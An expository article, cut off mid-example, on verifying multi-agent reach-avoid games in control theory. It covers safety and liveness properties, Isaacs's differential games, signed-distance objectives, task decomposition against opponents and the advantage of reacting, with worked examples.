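# Safety verification of reach-avoid games among several agents

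## What a reach-avoid game is and what it means to verify one

A reach-avoid game is a mathematical model of several agents moving in a shared system, each trying to reach its own target without first entering a failure state such as a collision. The agents may be cars, aircraft, robots or people. Verifying such a game means working out from which starting situations an agent can guarantee success, which strategy it should use, and what must be true of the other agents for the guarantee to hold. The subject grew out of military pursuit problems of the 1950s. Engineers now use it mainly for vehicles and robots that share space with others.

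### Three agents at a T-intersection

Two cars and a pedestrian arrive at a T-intersection. One driver wants to go straight, the other wants to turn left, and the pedestrian wants to use the crosswalk. *Back to the Future* (Anthony, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) uses this scene to test an algorithm, and its model of the scene contains all the basic parts of a reach-avoid game.

Five numbers describe each car: two for its position, and one each for its heading, the angle of its front wheels and its speed. Two numbers are enough for the pedestrian, who in this model can change velocity at once and so has only a position. The twelve numbers together are the joint state, written $x$. The dynamics are the rule that turns the joint state at one moment, plus what everybody does at that moment, into the joint state a tenth of a second later:

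$$x_{t+1} = f_t(x_t, u_t^1, u_t^2, u_t^3).$$

Here $u_t^i$ is the action of agent $i$ at time $t$. A driver's action is a steering rate for the front wheels and an acceleration; the pedestrian's is a velocity, up to some limit. A strategy is a rule that determines an agent's action from what the agent knows at that moment. An example is "brake for as long as the pedestrian is near my lane", which still makes sense when the pedestrian does something unexpected, unlike a fixed list of actions such as "brake for two seconds, then go".

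Each agent also has a target set and a failure set. Both are sets of joint states, because whether a collision occurs depends on the states of two agents. At the intersection, an agent's target set contains the joint states in which that agent has moved a certain distance ahead. The failure sets contain collisions and, for the cars, any departure from the permitted lanes.

A joint state can lie outside the failure set even when it is already too late to guarantee staying out of it. A car that is travelling at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is standing 8 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car hasn't hit anyone yet, but the driver can't prevent a collision. Most of the difficulty of verification comes from states like this one.

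### Safety, liveness and the requirement that joins them

Roboticists borrowed their names for the two halves of the requirement from computer science. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides what one must prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. "No collision" is a safety property and "I get across" is a liveness property. Either one is easy to satisfy on its own, because three agents who never move will never collide, and a driver who doesn't care about collisions can drive straight across.

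Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the division exact. When a run of a system breaks a safety property, there is an identifiable point at which it does so, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. With a liveness property no such point exists: whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still satisfy the property. They proved that every property of a run is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. One of their examples, which they call "until", has the form of a reach-avoid requirement: an event of one type eventually happens, and all the events before it are of another type. Put "the agent is in its target set" for the first type and "the agent is outside its failure set" for the second, and the result is very nearly the condition that Anthony and colleagues set for a game of $T$ steps. Agent $i$ succeeds if

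$$\text{for some } t \le T:\quad x_t \in \mathcal{T}^i \ \text{ and }\ x_\tau \notin \mathcal{F}^i \ \text{ for every } \tau \le t,$$

where $\mathcal{T}^i$ is the agent's target set and $\mathcal{F}^i$ its failure set. The order of events matters here. Arriving later does not make up for a crash on the way, but a crash after arrival doesn't count against the agent at all, which is awkward and has consequences for some of the algorithms.

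By Alpern and Schneider's definition, the deadline $T$ turns reaching the target from a liveness property into a safety property, because once the deadline has passed without the agent arriving, no continuation can help. People in robotics still call the reaching half liveness, which does little harm, but the distinction matters for proofs. To prove safety, one shows that some condition holds at the start and that no step can break it, whereas to prove that an agent eventually arrives, with no deadline, one typically needs a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot do so forever.

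### What one supposes about the others

The question that verification has to answer depends on who else can influence the system.

There may be no opposing player, only wind, a slippery road and error in the model. Engineers treat these together as a bounded disturbance and look for a controller that works for every disturbance within the bound, which makes the problem a game against nature. In *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), the winning set consists of the states from which some control brings the system to its target, for all disturbances, without entering the unsafe set on the way. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) uses a version without a target. It first defines the states from which even the best control cannot keep the system out of failure for a given length of time. The remaining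 states form the safe set for that length of time.

A controller that must cope with every disturbance, such as wind, is in the same position as one facing an opponent who always picks the worst disturbance. *Back to Base* (2025) therefore treats control and disturbance as two players with opposite objectives. Some formulations also give the disturbance an information advantage by letting it respond to the control at the same instant. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes the result as a conservative notion of safety. If the controller can win under these conditions, it should also cope with real wind, provided that the bound on the disturbance is right.

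When the opponent is real, the game has two sides and is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. A side may contain several agents, as when three patrol boats guard a harbour against two intruders. The goal is to find which side wins from each joint state. A single computation can answer this for both sides, because one wins exactly when the other loses.

The T-intersection fits neither description. It is a general-sum game, in which the agents' aims differ without being exactly opposed. The driver turning left gains nothing if the pedestrian fails to cross, and both want to avoid a collision, but they may want the same piece of road at the same moment. A game with only two players can also be general-sum. Two armed aircraft that are each trying to shoot down the other may both be destroyed, or both fly home. At the opposite extreme from zero-sum games, the players' aims coincide,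 as when two ships both want to miss each other. Isaacs, the founder of the theory, looked into that case after a series of air disasters. According to the preface reproduced in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, the same mathematics applies with "maximax" in place of minimax, because both players maximize the same quantity.

In a general-sum game, all the agents may succeed, or none, so there may be no single winner. The usual approach is to look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. One must then check whether an equilibrium exists in which every agent reaches its target without failure. Not every equilibrium meets this condition, since an agent may crash even when it cannot do better by changing its strategy alone.

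### How much an assurance is worth

A game can have Nash equilibria in which every agent succeeds even though no agent can guarantee its own success. Suppose that two drivers at a junction must each decide in advance whether to go first or second. If they choose differently, both get across. If both choose "first", they collide, and if both choose "second", they wait until the deadline has passed. The two outcomes in which both get across are Nash equilibria. Yet neither driver has a choice that works whatever the other does, because each choice fails if the other driver makes the same one. The starting state is therefore outside both drivers' winning sets.

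If the two drivers have different equilibria in mind, they crash or get stuck, even though each plays an equilibrium strategy. Real drivers watch each other and adjust, which helps a good deal, but the definition of an equilibrium doesn't specify how to agree on one.

The strongest assurance is a guarantee that holds whatever the other agents do. For one agent, this means treating all the others as a single opponent, which turns a general-sum game into a zero-sum one. The guarantee covers only behaviour the model permits, so it no longer holds if a pedestrian runs faster than the assumed top speed. Requiring such a guarantee also makes an agent very cautious. Against an oncoming driver determined to hit somebody, a car can win from hardly any starting position on a narrow road, so a car that required this guarantee might never drive.

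Anthony and colleagues try a compromise in a second example, with two cars on a two-lane street. The oncoming driver tries to cause a collision for a fixed time and then starts to cooperate. The other car gets past safely when the hostility lasts one second, but the algorithm's solution ends in a collision when it lasts two. The paper calls this collision unavoidable, which is a little strong. The algorithm improves a trajectory by small changes, so it could have missed a way to escape.

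An equilibrium gives a weaker assurance, because it depends on the other agents following their equilibrium strategies. Such algorithms often look for something weaker still, a local Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by a *small* change of strategy. A driver might do much better with a large change, such as letting the other car through first instead of squeezing past in front of it, and then there is little reason to expect that driver to stick to the solution.

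A successful simulation is the weakest evidence of all. It shows that particular strategies worked from a particular start, as they did for all three agents in the published run of the intersection. Lamport observed that concurrent processes have too many possible execution sequences to test exhaustively, and agents on a road are no easier to test. Trying ten values for each of the twelve numbers in the joint state would require a trillion starting points, even without varying the agents' behaviour. Simulation is much better at refuting a guarantee, because a single run that ends in a crash from a supposedly winning state disproves it.

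### Isaacs and the homicidal chauffeur

The worst-case view is the oldest part of the subject. Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician who had worked on propellers and guided missiles, joined the RAND Corporation in 1948, which then did mostly military research for the US Air Force. MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs* quotes his recollection of discussions there about how a missile should chase an aircraft. Somebody would propose a scheme, and somebody else would think of a turn that defeated it. Isaacs realized that the question had no answer unless one also asked "what optimal evasive scheme for the aircraft?" This led to the theory of differential games, in which the state changes continuously according to differential equations.

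Colleagues called the theory "Too hard" and "Not rigorous", and a journal rejected the first report, *Games of Pursuit* (1951), a decision Isaacs himself considered partly justified. Isaacs worked on the formal definition in *Differential Games II* (1954), but RAND would not put substantial resources into the project, and he left that year. According to Breitner's *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, the theory stayed in internal RAND papers until Isaacs's book came out in 1965.

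*Games of Pursuit* already contained the best-known example, which came to be called the homicidal chauffeur. A driver in a large empty parking lot tries to run down a pedestrian, who must hold out until rescue comes. The car is faster but cannot turn tightly, while the pedestrian is slow but can change direction at once. In LaValle's version, in *Differential Game Theory* (2020), the driver wins by coming within a fixed distance of the pedestrian. For given speeds, turning ability and capture distance, the joint states divide into those from which the driver wins and those from which the pedestrian does. The game is harder to solve than it looks. Coates, in *An Investigation of the Homicidal Chauffeur Differential Game*, noted that people often cite it although its complete solution is not readily available, and then solved it for the range of speeds and distances that Isaacs first studied.

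The surface between the two regions is called the barrier, and if both sides play well the joint state never crosses it. Exarchos, Tsiotras and Pachter (2014), in *On the Suicidal Pedestrian Differential Game*, found it exactly for the game with the roles reversed, where a nimble pedestrian tries to hit a car that is at least as fast. Only the pedestrian's position relative to the car matters, which reduces the state from five variables to two. If the pedestrian has half the car's speed and is already at the edge of the capture distance, their formula shows that the pedestrian can force contact from anywhere within 120 degrees of the car's nose, on either side. If the pedestrian is in the remaining wedge behind the car, the car can drive away. The barrier starts from the two edges of this wedge.

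This reversed game is useful in practice because it identifies the region around a ship or aircraft within which another craft could force a collision. Even a malicious craft could not force one from outside that region. The game assumes that the pursuer can turn instantly. Such a pursuer can copy any less agile one of the same speed, so the ship's crew can apply the guarantee without knowing how tightly the other vessel turns.

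Isaacs distinguished games of kind, whose outcome is an event that either happens or does not, such as capture, from games of degree, whose outcome is a quantity, such as the time until capture. A reach-avoid game is a game of kind, because an agent either reaches its target without failure or does not. Many modern methods nevertheless treat it as a game of degree. They assign each trajectory a number whose sign indicates success or failure and whose size measures the margin.

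## How targets and failures are written as functions

To score a trajectory with a single number, researchers first describe each agent's target set and failure set with two functions of the joint state. The target margin $l$ is at most 0 inside the target set and positive outside it. The failure margin $g$ is positive inside the failure set and at most 0 outside it. Low values of both functions are good for the agent, so the agent minimizes the score. Many papers use the opposite signs and let the agent maximize, which doesn't change the results.

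### Signed distance

The usual choice of margin is signed distance. Outside the target, $l$ is the distance to the nearest point of the target. Inside the target, it is minus the distance to the nearest point outside. For a pedestrian whose target is the far pavement, $l$ is 3 with 3 metres of road left to cross, and −1 when the pedestrian is a metre past the kerb. For the failure set, $g$ has the opposite sign, so a car that is 2 metres clear of an obstacle has $g = -2$. By convention, the target includes its edge, but the failure set does not.

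Signed distance has no jumps, because moving the state by a metre changes it by at most a metre. An algorithm that improves a trajectory by small changes can use it to determine which changes bring the car closer to an obstacle. The algorithm could not do this with a function that returned 1 for "failed" and 0 for "not failed", although that function would contain the same yes-or-no information.

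The modeller can use any continuous function with the right sign. In the example with the hostile oncoming driver, Anthony and colleagues count it as a failure if the car collides, leaves the road or turns its front wheels more than 30 degrees. The modeller then has to decide how many degrees of steering are as bad as one metre of overlap with another car. This decision can affect which trajectory an algorithm selects, but it doesn't affect which trajectories succeed, because that depends only on the sign.

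### Minimum, maximum and the trouble with averages

When a value of at most 0 means "satisfied", the minimum expresses "or" and the maximum expresses "and". This works because the smaller of two numbers is at most 0 exactly when at least one of them is, and the larger is at most 0 exactly when both are. A car that may park in either of two bays has the target margin $\min\{l_1, l_2\}$, and a car that must keep clear of two obstacles has the failure margin $\max\{g_1, g_2\}$. Similarly, "at some moment" is a minimum over all moments, and "at every moment" is a maximum.

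Engineers more often score a trajectory by adding up or averaging a cost over time, but Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2020), in *Approximate Solutions to a Class of Reachability Games*, point out that such a score can indicate safety for an unsafe trajectory. Suppose one car keeps a clearance of 1 metre for ten time steps, so that $g = -1$ throughout. Another car has $g = -5$ for nine steps and $g = 1$ for one step, in which it hits something. The averages are −1 and −4.4, so the car that crashed gets the better score. The maxima are −1 and 1, so scoring by the maximum correctly marks only the second car as unsafe.

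A heavier penalty for crashing does not really fix this. Raising the penalty from 1 to 50 lifts the average over ten steps to 0.5, but another ninety uneventful steps at −5 bring it back down to −4.45. A separate constraint could forbid collisions while keeping the average, but Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin note that such constraints are typically nonconvex and make the problem harder to solve.

### The reach-avoid objective

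The same translation turns the condition for success, "in the target at some moment, and outside the failure set at every moment up to then", into the reach-avoid objective for a game that ends at time $T$:

$$J = \min_{0 \le t \le T}\ \max\Big\{\, l(t),\ \max_{\tau \le t} g(\tau) \Big\}.$$

Here $l(t)$ and $g(t)$ are the target and failure margins of the trajectory's state at time $t$. For each $t$, the outer maximum is the larger of the target margin at $t$ and the largest failure margin up to $t$. It is at most 0 only if the agent is in the target at $t$ and has not failed by then. The minimum then picks out the time at which this value is lowest.

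With signed distances, the size of $J$ also measures the margin of success. If $J = -1$, the agent would still have succeeded with a target a metre smaller on every side and a failure set a metre larger. A positive $J$ is less informative, since $J = 1$ could mean that the agent missed the target by a metre or ended up a metre deep in an obstacle.

Putting $g$ inside the maximum keeps the best achievable score from jumping from one starting state to the next. Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014) explain in *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* that such jumps generally occur, and cause numerical trouble, if trajectories are scored by their closest approach to the target and those that fail are disallowed. With $g$ included, the score no longer measures the distance to the target, but its sign still separates success from failure.

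One can also compute $J$ backward from the end of the game. Write $J(t)$ for the objective of the part of the trajectory from time $t$ onward, and set $J(T+1) = \infty$, because an agent that has not arrived when time runs out has lost. Then

$$J(t) = \max\big\{\, g(t),\ \min\{J(t+1),\, l(t)\} \big\}.$$

The inner minimum selects the better option for the agent, either counting its present position as the arrival or relying on a later one. The failure margin $g(t)$ applies in both cases. Methods for solving whole games build on this recursion because each step uses only the present margins and the result of the following step.

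For example, a trajectory from $t = 0$ to $t = 4$ might have $l = (5, 2, -1, 1, 3)$ and $g = (-3, -2, -2, -1, 1)$. The agent reaches its target at $t = 2$, then leaves it and enters the failure set at $t = 4$.

| $t$ | $l(t)$ | $g(t)$ | Worst $g$ so far | Larger of $l(t)$ and worst $g$ so far | $J(t)$ from the recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −3 | −3 | 5 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
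| 2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The smallest entry in the fifth column is −1, and working the recursion from the bottom row up also gives −1 at $t = 0$. The trajectory therefore counts as a success under this objective, although it ends in a failure.

### Safety after arrival

The condition for success disregards a crash after arrival, and the objective inherits this. Fisac and colleagues write down an alternative that covers the whole game:

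$$J_{\text{always}} = \max\Big\{\min_{0 \le t \le T} l(t),\ \max_{0 \le t \le T} g(t)\Big\}.$$

For the five-step trajectory, the score is $\max\{-1, 1\} = 1$, a failure. In a task scored this way, called a reach-and-always-avoid task, the agent must reach the target at some time and stay out of the failure set for the whole game.

The right version depends on whether the game ends on arrival. If an intruder wins by touching a harbour wall, nothing later matters. A car that has crossed a junction is still on the road, and it may drift into an obstacle because the plain objective doesn't penalise collisions after arrival. The stricter version does, but only up to time $T$, so a car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall at $T$ can still satisfy it.

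Stopping on arrival does not always prevent a later failure. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) simulates a drug that enters the blood and leaves through the kidneys. The target is a certain total exposure in the blood, and failure is a toxic concentration in the kidneys. The opponent is uncertainty about how fast the drug moves and leaves. The controller based on the plain reach-avoid objective raises the blood concentration quickly and reaches the target, but the concentration in the kidneys later becomes toxic. Ending the treatment when the target is reached doesn't prevent this, because the drug already in the blood still has to pass through the kidneys. The controller based on the reach-and-always-avoid objective meets both requirements.

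The same paper proves that two ordinary computations solve this stricter task, even against an opponent. The first ignores the target and finds, for every state and time, how well the agent can stay out of the failure set until the end. The second shrinks the target to the part from which the agent can avoid failure until the end, then solves a plain reach-avoid game for this smaller target. In the example, this means reaching the required exposure with little enough drug left in the blood that the kidneys can cope.

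The objective also does not depend on when the agent arrives. With a deadline this is harmless, because waiting too long worsens the agent's best achievable score. Without one, the agent may never reach its target. For example, a car parked one street from its target with unlimited time gets the same score whether it drives now or tomorrow, so a rule that always picks an action with the best achievable score may pick "wait" every day. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) shows that this can happen even when the scores are exactly right, and solves it with a strategy that depends on the states already visited as well as the present one.

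### Several agents

In a game with several agents, each agent $i$ has its own margins $l^i$ and $g^i$ and so its own objective $J^i$, but all of these are functions of the same joint state. Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin use a typical collision margin in a game with three vehicles:

$$g^1 = \bar d - \min\{d^{12}, d^{13}\},$$

where $\bar d$ is the separation the vehicles should keep and $d^{12}$ and $d^{13}$ are the distances from vehicle 1 to the other two. If the separation should be 3 metres, vehicle 2 is 5 metres away and vehicle 3 is 2.5 metres away, then $g^1$ is 0.5, which is a failure for vehicle 1. Vehicle 3 measures the same 2.5 metres, so with the same rule it fails as well.

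A collision normally lies in the failure sets of both agents, and the functions don't indicate who is to blame. For example, a parked car and the car that runs into it get the same positive margin. A modeller has to add right of way explicitly, for instance by making "in the junction while the other car has priority" a failure for one driver only. Otherwise the model doesn't distinguish a driver who forces others to swerve from the drivers who swerve.

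Timing can break the symmetry in an unintended way. Suppose car A reaches its target beyond the junction, and a second later car B, still on its way, drives into A. Under the plain objective, A has succeeded and B has failed, whichever of them caused the crash.

The margins also determine who is hostile. In the two-lane example, Anthony and colleagues define the oncoming driver's *target* as hitting the other car or forcing it off the road, which the driver must do before leaving the road. By the rule for "or", the target margin is the smaller of two distances, the gap between the cars and the other car's distance from the road's edge. Once the hostile phase is over, the other car's failure set also includes mistakes by the oncoming car, such as leaving the road, because the model then lets a single player choose the controls of both cars, and that player shouldn't be able to save one by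 wrecking the other.

### Targets that move and limits that bend

The target and failure sets can change over time. For example, a lift is a target only while its doors are open, and a train is a moving obstacle. Fisac and colleagues handle such cases by defining the sets over pairs of state and time, so the margins become $l(x,t)$ and $g(x,t)$. The target can then move, split in two or disappear. If the margins are signed distances in this combined space, they include time as well as position. A passenger standing in the right place one second before the doors open is then outside the target by only one unit of time.

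Moving sets can represent objects whose movements everybody knows in advance. If a train's driver can react, the train is another agent, and its position belongs in the joint state. Fisac and colleagues solved games with moving sets without significantly more computation than fixed sets require. The earlier approach added time to the state as another dimension, which multiplies the computation.

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (Mballo, Lee and Tomlin, 2025) distinguishes hard constraints, which must always hold, from soft ones, which the agent may break for at most $Q$ seconds in total. For example, to reduce wear, a manufacturer may recommend a narrower range of speeds than an aircraft can fly at without stalling or breaking, and the aircraft could leave that range for a few seconds to avoid a crash. The agent must be back within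 the soft limits when it reaches the target.

The method tracks time spent outside the soft limits by adding a variable $z$ to the state. It starts at $Q$, falls by one per second while the agent is outside those limits, and otherwise stays constant. The attempt succeeds only if $z$ is at least 0 on arrival, so $-z$ is included with $l$ inside the maximum. Adding up over time is a suitable way to judge wear, though not collisions. With $Q = 0$, the method gives the ordinary winning set, in which all constraints are hard, and increasing $Q$ never shrinks this set.

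The main example of Mballo and colleagues is an airliner, modelled on the DC-9-30, that has lost its engines and must land in uncertain wind. Its speed must stay between 61 and 83 metres per second, with a recommended range of 66 to 78. It must touch down with a vertical speed of at most 0.91 metres per second. They computed the winning set for budgets of 0, 5 and 10 seconds. The aircraft can land safely from above roughly 22 metres only by leaving the recommended range. Treating that range as a hard limit would have excluded all those states from the winning set.

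The budget counts only time, so exceeding the recommended speed by 1 metre per second uses it up as fast as exceeding it by 4. The extra variable also changes its rate abruptly at the edge of the soft limits, which brings back the jumps that the reach-avoid objective was meant to avoid. Mballo and colleagues replace the abrupt change with a steep ramp and prove that the result approaches the true one as the ramp gets steeper. They also derive an error bound that would keep the approximate winning set conservative, but evaluating it at every point of their grid took too much computation. In a simpler landing example they used a small fixed allowance instead, which they justify partly by noting that the computed sets had stopped changing.

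### Several targets, and an opponent

A courier robot may have to collect a parcel and then deliver it. For a single trajectory, the objective of such a task can be written with minimum and maximum, which can express any combination of "first", "then", "and" and "or". The value function gives the objective that results from each starting state when both sides play optimally. With an opponent, combining the value functions of the parts by the same rules generally does not give the value function of the whole task.

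*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The state is a single number, like the position of a cart on a rail, and starts at −2. The agent can push the cart forward at a speed of up to 1, and the opponent can add any speed between −1 and 1. The agent succeeds if the cart is between −1 and 1 at some time up to $t = 4$, *or* if it is below 1 at exactly $t = 4$. The opponent can keep the cart from ever reaching the interval by always pushing backward, or make it end at 2 or beyond by always pushing forward. The agent therefore can't guarantee either condition on its own, but it always meets at least one, because a cart that ends at 1 or beyond must have crossed the interval on the way. The two separate value functions and their minimum all wrongly classify this starting state as lost.

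There is a way of splitting tasks that does survive an opponent, under one condition. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, consider tasks in which an agent must reach a target without failing and then carry out some further task. For the courier, one first computes the value function $V_0$ of the delivery alone, for every state and time at which it might begin. One then replaces the margin $l$ of the collection point by

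$$\tilde l(x,t) = \max\{\, l(x,t),\ V_0(x,t) \,\}.$$

The rule for "and" limits this new target to the states at the collection point from which the robot can still guarantee the delivery. The last step is to solve an ordinary reach-avoid game for this target, which gives the exact value function of the whole task.

The condition concerns the moment $s$ at which the agent switches from the first part to the second. On any given trajectory, the requirement "obey the first constraints until $s$, then do the rest" must not become easier as $s$ grows. If $J_0(s)$ is the objective of the remaining task when it starts at time $s$, then for all $t \le s_1 \le s_2$

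$$\max\Big\{\max_{t \le \tau \le s_1} g(\tau),\ J_0(s_1)\Big\} \ \le\ \max\Big\{\max_{t \le \tau \le s_2} g(\tau),\ J_0(s_2)\Big\}.$$

This monotonicity condition holds for a delivery with a fixed deadline and unchanged constraints, because starting later only leaves less time. It can fail when the constraints become stricter after the first target is reached. For example, if a drone must avoid a crowd only while carrying a parcel, collecting the parcel after the crowd has left makes the rest of the task easier. Without an opponent, the splitting works even when the condition fails.

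In the paper's counterexample, a boat without an engine starts at position 0 at time 0, and the opponent sets the current anywhere between −1 and 1. The boat has to pass a checkpoint and then still be sailing at some time between 4 and 5. It can pass the checkpoint by being below 1.5 at some time between 1 and 2, or by being below 2.75 at some time between 3 and 4. After passing the checkpoint, it must not be at or below 1.5 at any time between 2 and 3.

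The boat always succeeds. At time 1 it cannot be beyond position 1, so just afterwards it is still below 1.5 and can pass the checkpoint. If it stays above 1.5 from time 2 to time 3, that early passage counts. Otherwise, it is at 2.5 at most at time 3, so just afterwards it is still below 2.75 and passes the checkpoint when the restriction no longer applies.

The splitting method nevertheless classifies the boat as losing, because it accepts a passage only if the boat can guarantee the rest of the task from there. The boat cannot do this after an early passage, since the opponent may push it back into the restricted zone. It cannot rely on the late passage either, because if the current runs forward at full speed, the boat is already beyond 2.75 when that opportunity comes. Which passage counts becomes clear only afterwards, but the method has to certify the switch when it happens.

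The condition does hold for several useful kinds of task. One is reach-and-always-avoid, where the remaining task is to stay out of the failure set until the end. Another is a fixed sequence of targets, provided that the constraints never get stricter along the way. A third is a set of targets that can be reached in any order under unchanged constraints, though computing the result for each possible order and taking the best can give the wrong answer. In their drug-dosing paper, Hirsch and colleagues describe a case in which the opponent decides the order. It can prevent the agent from following any order fixed in advance, but it cannot stop the agent from reaching both targets.

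For two targets with margins $l_1$ and $l_2$, the exact method uses the combined target

$$\tilde l = \min\big\{\max\{l_1, V_2\},\ \max\{l_2, V_1\}\big\},$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the value functions for reaching each target alone. The agent thus aims for whichever target it can reach while the other is still within its power, and the opponent's choices may settle which one that is. The paper applies this to a simulated cell in which two proteins inactivate each other by binding together, and each must at some time exceed a certain concentration. A controller that tries to raise both at once fails, while one based on the combined target coordinates the production of the two proteins over time and succeeds.

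With more than two targets, the any-order method needs a separate value function for every possible set of targets still to be reached. For ten targets, this takes 1,023 reach-avoid computations, compared with ten when the order is fixed.

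## Who knows what, and what counts as winning

The best way to play a game depends on what each side knows when it acts. Changing what a side knows can therefore change who wins, even if the dynamics, the target and the failure set stay the same.

### Plans, feedback and reactions

An open-loop plan fixes an agent's actions for the whole game in advance, as a function of time alone, while a feedback strategy chooses each action from the current joint state. Suppose a car must stay within half a metre of the centre of its lane for two seconds. The driver can move it sideways at up to 2 metres per second, and wind can add up to 1 metre per second in either direction. A feedback strategy can keep the car within these limits by steering back towards the centre whenever it drifts. No open-loop plan can guarantee this, because the car's final position under a steady full-strength wind from the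 left would be 4 metres from its final position under the same wind from the right, and the permitted strip is only 1 metre wide.

Most of the theory uses non-anticipative strategies instead. Such a strategy $\beta$ maps the opponent's sequence of actions $a$ to a sequence of responses $\beta[a]$. If two action sequences $a$ and $\hat a$ agree up to some time $s$, the responses $\beta[a]$ and $\beta[\hat a]$ must also agree up to time $s$, so the player can react to the opponent's past and present actions but not to future ones.

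A driver with a feedback strategy sees where the other car is, while a driver with a non-anticipative strategy has the advantage of also knowing how the other driver is turning the wheel at that instant. Real drivers don't have this information, but theorists usually give it to the opponent to be cautious. Non-anticipative strategies also avoid a technical problem, since two feedback strategies that both switch abruptly can lead to a differential equation with no solution.

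### The advantage of reacting

Let $a$ be the action of the agent, who minimises the objective $J$, and $b$ the action of the opponent, who maximises it. If the opponent may react, the result is the upper value. If the agent may react, it is the lower value:

$$V^+(x,t) = \sup_{\beta}\,\inf_{a}\, J(x,t,a,\beta[a]), \qquad V^-(x,t) = \inf_{\alpha}\,\sup_{b}\, J(x,t,\alpha[b],b).$$

The symbols sup and inf mean maximum and minimum, but also cover results that a player can get as close to as it likes without reaching. Reacting can only help, so $V^- \le V^+$ everywhere. Fisac and colleagues conclude that the winning sets are nested, meaning that if an agent can win from a state when the opponent reacts, it can also win from that state when it reacts itself.

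In the formula for $V^+$, the agent picks its actions after the opponent's strategy $\beta$ is fixed. This is a weaker requirement than an open-loop plan, which is a single sequence of actions that beats every $\beta$. In the windy lane, the driver can counter each strategy of the wind, but no single sequence of actions works against all of them. Fisac and colleagues' written definition of the winning set puts the two choices in the wrong order for an opponent that reacts, so it describes the open-loop game and doesn't match their upper value.

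A very small game shows how much reacting can matter. The state is a single number $x$ that starts at 1 and changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ab,$$

where each player can choose only −1 or +1. The agent wins if $x$ is at most 0 at some time within 2 seconds. If the agent reacts, it always chooses the opposite of $b$. The product is then −1, and $x$ reaches 0 after one second. If the opponent reacts, it always copies $a$, so the product is +1 and $x$ climbs to 3. With the target margin $l = x$, the lower value is −1 and the upper value is 1. Whoever reacts second wins, as in a game of matching pennies in which one player sees the other's coin first. Over the same two seconds, an agent that reacts wins from every state up to $x = 2$. An agent whose opponent reacts wins only from states that are already in the target.

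### When the order does not matter

Isaacs's condition identifies the games in which neither side gains by reacting. Let $f(x,a,b,t)$ be the velocity of the joint state, and let $p$ be the gradient of the value function, which points in the direction in which the value rises fastest. The product $f \cdot p$ is then the rate at which the motion raises the value. The condition is that for every $x$, $t$ and $p$,

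$$\min_a \max_b\, f(x,a,b,t)\cdot p \;=\; \max_b \min_a\, f(x,a,b,t)\cdot p.$$

The upper value solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality that contains the left-hand side, and the lower value solves the one that contains the right-hand side. If the two sides are equal, both values solve the same inequality, and they are equal because its solution is unique. The condition fails in the game with $dx/dt = ab$, where the left-hand side is +1 and the right-hand side is −1 when $p = 1$.

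Separately controlled vehicles usually meet the condition. Each has its own engine and steering, so $f \cdot p$ is the sum of a term that only $a$ affects and a term that only $b$ affects. One player minimises the first term and the other maximises the second, so the order of the minimum and maximum makes no difference. In one of Fisac and colleagues' examples, an attacker moves in the plane at a speed of up to 2 while a defender moves along a line at up to 3. Both sides of the condition equal $-2\,\|p_A\| + 3\,|p_D|$, where $p_A$ and $p_D$ are the parts of the gradient for the attacker's and the defender's positions.

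When a controller and a disturbance act on the same vehicle, the condition may still hold, but the modeller has to check. If both players in the small game can choose any number between −1 and +1, each can choose 0 and stop $x$ from moving. Both sides of the condition are then 0, and the agent loses from $x = 1$ whichever player reacts to the other. Reacting was an advantage in the original game only because neither player could choose a value between −1 and +1.

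An agent that can win against a reacting opponent can do so without seeing the opponent's actions. The minimizing action on the left-hand side depends only on the state and the time, and Fisac and colleagues note that applying it at each state as a feedback policy gives a winning strategy.

### Reading the winner off the sign

A trajectory succeeds when its objective is at most 0. Level set theorems accordingly identify the states from which the agent wins as exactly those where the value is at most 0. Fisac and colleagues stated such a theorem for both the upper and the lower value, but *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) showed that it can fail where the value is exactly zero. Fisac and Tomlin co-wrote both papers.

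When the opponent reacts and the agent minimises, the corrected theorem reads

$$\text{the agent wins} \iff V^+ < 0, \qquad \text{the opponent wins} \iff V^+ \ge 0.$$

Besides the usual continuity assumptions, it has two conditions. First, the reacting player's set of possible velocities must be convex, meaning that if the opponent can produce two velocities for a given state and agent's action, it can also produce every velocity between them. A wind that adds any velocity within a disc satisfies this. Second, the agent's target must be open and its obstacles closed, so touching the edge of the target doesn't count as arriving, but touching the edge of an obstacle counts as a collision. The usual convention is the reverse. Hirsch and colleagues trace the missing convexity condition to a standard 2005 paper by Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, and the problem with closed targets to the theorem of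 Fisac and colleagues.

Their example for the second condition uses the system

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = a + b, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = 1,$$

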